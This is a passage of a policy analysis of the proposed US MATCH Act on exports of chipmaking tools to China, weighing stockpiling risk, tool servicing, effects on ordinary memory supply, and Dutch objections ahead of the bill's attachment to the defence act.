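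If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the 240 days would end in late August 2027 and the extension in late October. At the 2025 rate of 89 a year, Chinese factories could import almost 60 more immersion scanners by August and over 70 by October. The committee recognised the risk of stockpiling, but it required officials to report what they had done to prevent it only if they wanted the extension.

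The eight months matter even more for via etchers, because CXMT needs few of them. By the earlier estimate, about six etching systems could cut the vias for all the HBM wafers it is likely to process in 2028, so a few Japanese deliveries before the deadline could cover its needs for years.

A company-wide ban would have a better chance of slowing CXMT by blocking purchases it cannot easily make early. CXMT plans to expand its ordinary DRAM lines as well as its HBM, and for that it needs scanners, inspection tools and a steady supply of parts. To stockpile all of these, CXMT would have to guess years ahead which ones will run short, whereas a ban on listed machines leaves that guess to Washington.

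### Whether machines fail within a year

Supporters expect the limits on servicing to work faster than the limits on sales. Etchers and scanners need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate them, replace worn parts and fix faults. Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk predict that, without this help, all such tools in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year.

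ChinaTalk itself doubts the prediction. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and subcontractors do some of the work. If the companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher pay. Only some specialised jobs need staff from abroad.

Parts are a bigger problem. A DUV scanner's laser wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might take over from these suppliers, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether the bill would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering replacements. The committee's text seems fairly clear for key facilities, since it covers all applicable items going to them, but the effect would depend on enforcement.

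YMTC's experience is better evidence than either prediction. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022 and applied strict licensing rules to sales to it, and American toolmakers cannot service its advanced lines. If etch and deposition machines failed within a year without service from their makers, YMTC's American machines would have stopped working by early 2024. Instead, the company is preparing to open a third factory. It may have bought parts through intermediaries, as SMIC did, and it began replacing American technology in 2019, but CXMT could also use intermediaries and switch away from American technology.

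SK Hynix's dispute with Hanmi seems to suggest the opposite, because Hanmi threatened SK Hynix's production within months by withdrawing its service engineers. But those engineers left along with their employer, while most of ASML's Chinese staff would stay in China. Scanners are also more complex than the tools YMTC has kept running, and ASML has never withdrawn its service from China, so the claim is untested on scanners. They would more likely lose precision and working hours gradually than stop suddenly. That would hurt CXMT, which uses a lot of scanner time, more than Huawei, whose 2026 processors need only about 15 scanners.

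The sponsors have since softened this part of the bill. The version introduced in the US Congress called on allies to refuse licences for servicing at covered plants. The committee's text requires a licence for servicing but sets no explicit policy of refusal, while spare parts still face a presumption of denial. If ChinaTalk is right that parts matter more than labour, the sponsors relaxed the less useful of the two restrictions.

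Withdrawing service could also help China build scanners. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, told The Economist that Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese scanner maker, would probably take over servicing ASML's machines and could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data.

### Ordinary chips and research budgets

The Economist's main objection is that the bill would hurt industries that have little to do with AI. Without new immersion scanners, China could not expand its production of 28 nm chips for cars and consumer electronics. The bill would also hurt supplies of older memory while the industry is counting on Chinese factories to bring down soaring prices.

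If CXMT starts 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and uses 30,000 of them for HBM, more than 90% of its production will be ordinary DRAM. A ban on every tool for CXMT would therefore restrict about eleven wafers of ordinary memory for each wafer of HBM. It would mostly slow CXMT's growth, since the company would keep the machines it has, but buyers of phones and computers would still pay higher prices. A control on via tools would be much more selective, because ordinary DRAM has no through-silicon vias.

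The Hindustan Times article also warns that lost sales would shrink the research budgets that keep Western toolmakers ahead. The danger to ASML looks small at the moment. The company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China, according to the German investor article *ASML Aktie*. But it also expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, so it could probably sell many of those production slots elsewhere. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend more on China and may be in a weaker position.

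The third objection is that the bill would help Chinese toolmakers grow faster. Bernstein estimates that their share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth happened under the existing, narrower controls, so it shows that Chinese tools are already replacing foreign ones, but not how much a wider ban would speed this up.

Supporters think the bill's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Moolenaar argues in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership* that it would put American and allied toolmakers on equal terms and keep the next decade of chipmaking growth out of China. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the bill critical to the allies' lead in advanced chips and says China is making widespread efforts to exploit gaps in the current rules.

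### The Dutch objection and the vote

The Dutch government has protested against the bill, and the European Union has joined the protest. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it.

Amuse on X argues that a fixed deadline would weaken Trump's bargaining position in such talks. If Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at a few advanced Chinese plants in exchange for keeping case-by-case licences for older factories, a president might reasonably prefer that to a wider ban that took effect much later. But under the MATCH Act, he could accept the offer only if it had the same practical effect as the American rules. According to the article, American officials in Trump's first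 term persuaded the Dutch to let an EUV licence lapse by showing them an intelligence assessment.

That example involved a machine that had not yet shipped. Immersion scanners are an established business worth billions of euros a year, and persuasion has done much less to stop their sale. The affiliates rule shows a different risk of presidential discretion, since the administration gave up a control on Chinese chip firms in exchange for concessions on minerals. The bargain may have been good for the United States overall, but it did nothing to limit China's chipmaking. Whether the MATCH Act is an improvement therefore depends partly on how free a president should be to trade chip controls for other things.

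On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence act. Two bills on AI chips would also be attached. Congress had not yet passed the defence act, although it has passed one every year for half a century. The White House could still seek changes, and had reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

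If the MATCH Act passed, the administration would still decide how strictly to apply it, and ChinaTalk expects it to do little more than the minimum. Officials would judge whether an ally's licensing had the same practical effect as America's, and the June version of the bill lets them certify this to Congress confidentially. If they accepted Dutch or Japanese rules that still let machines through, CXMT could keep buying Japanese tools that etch through-silicon vias.
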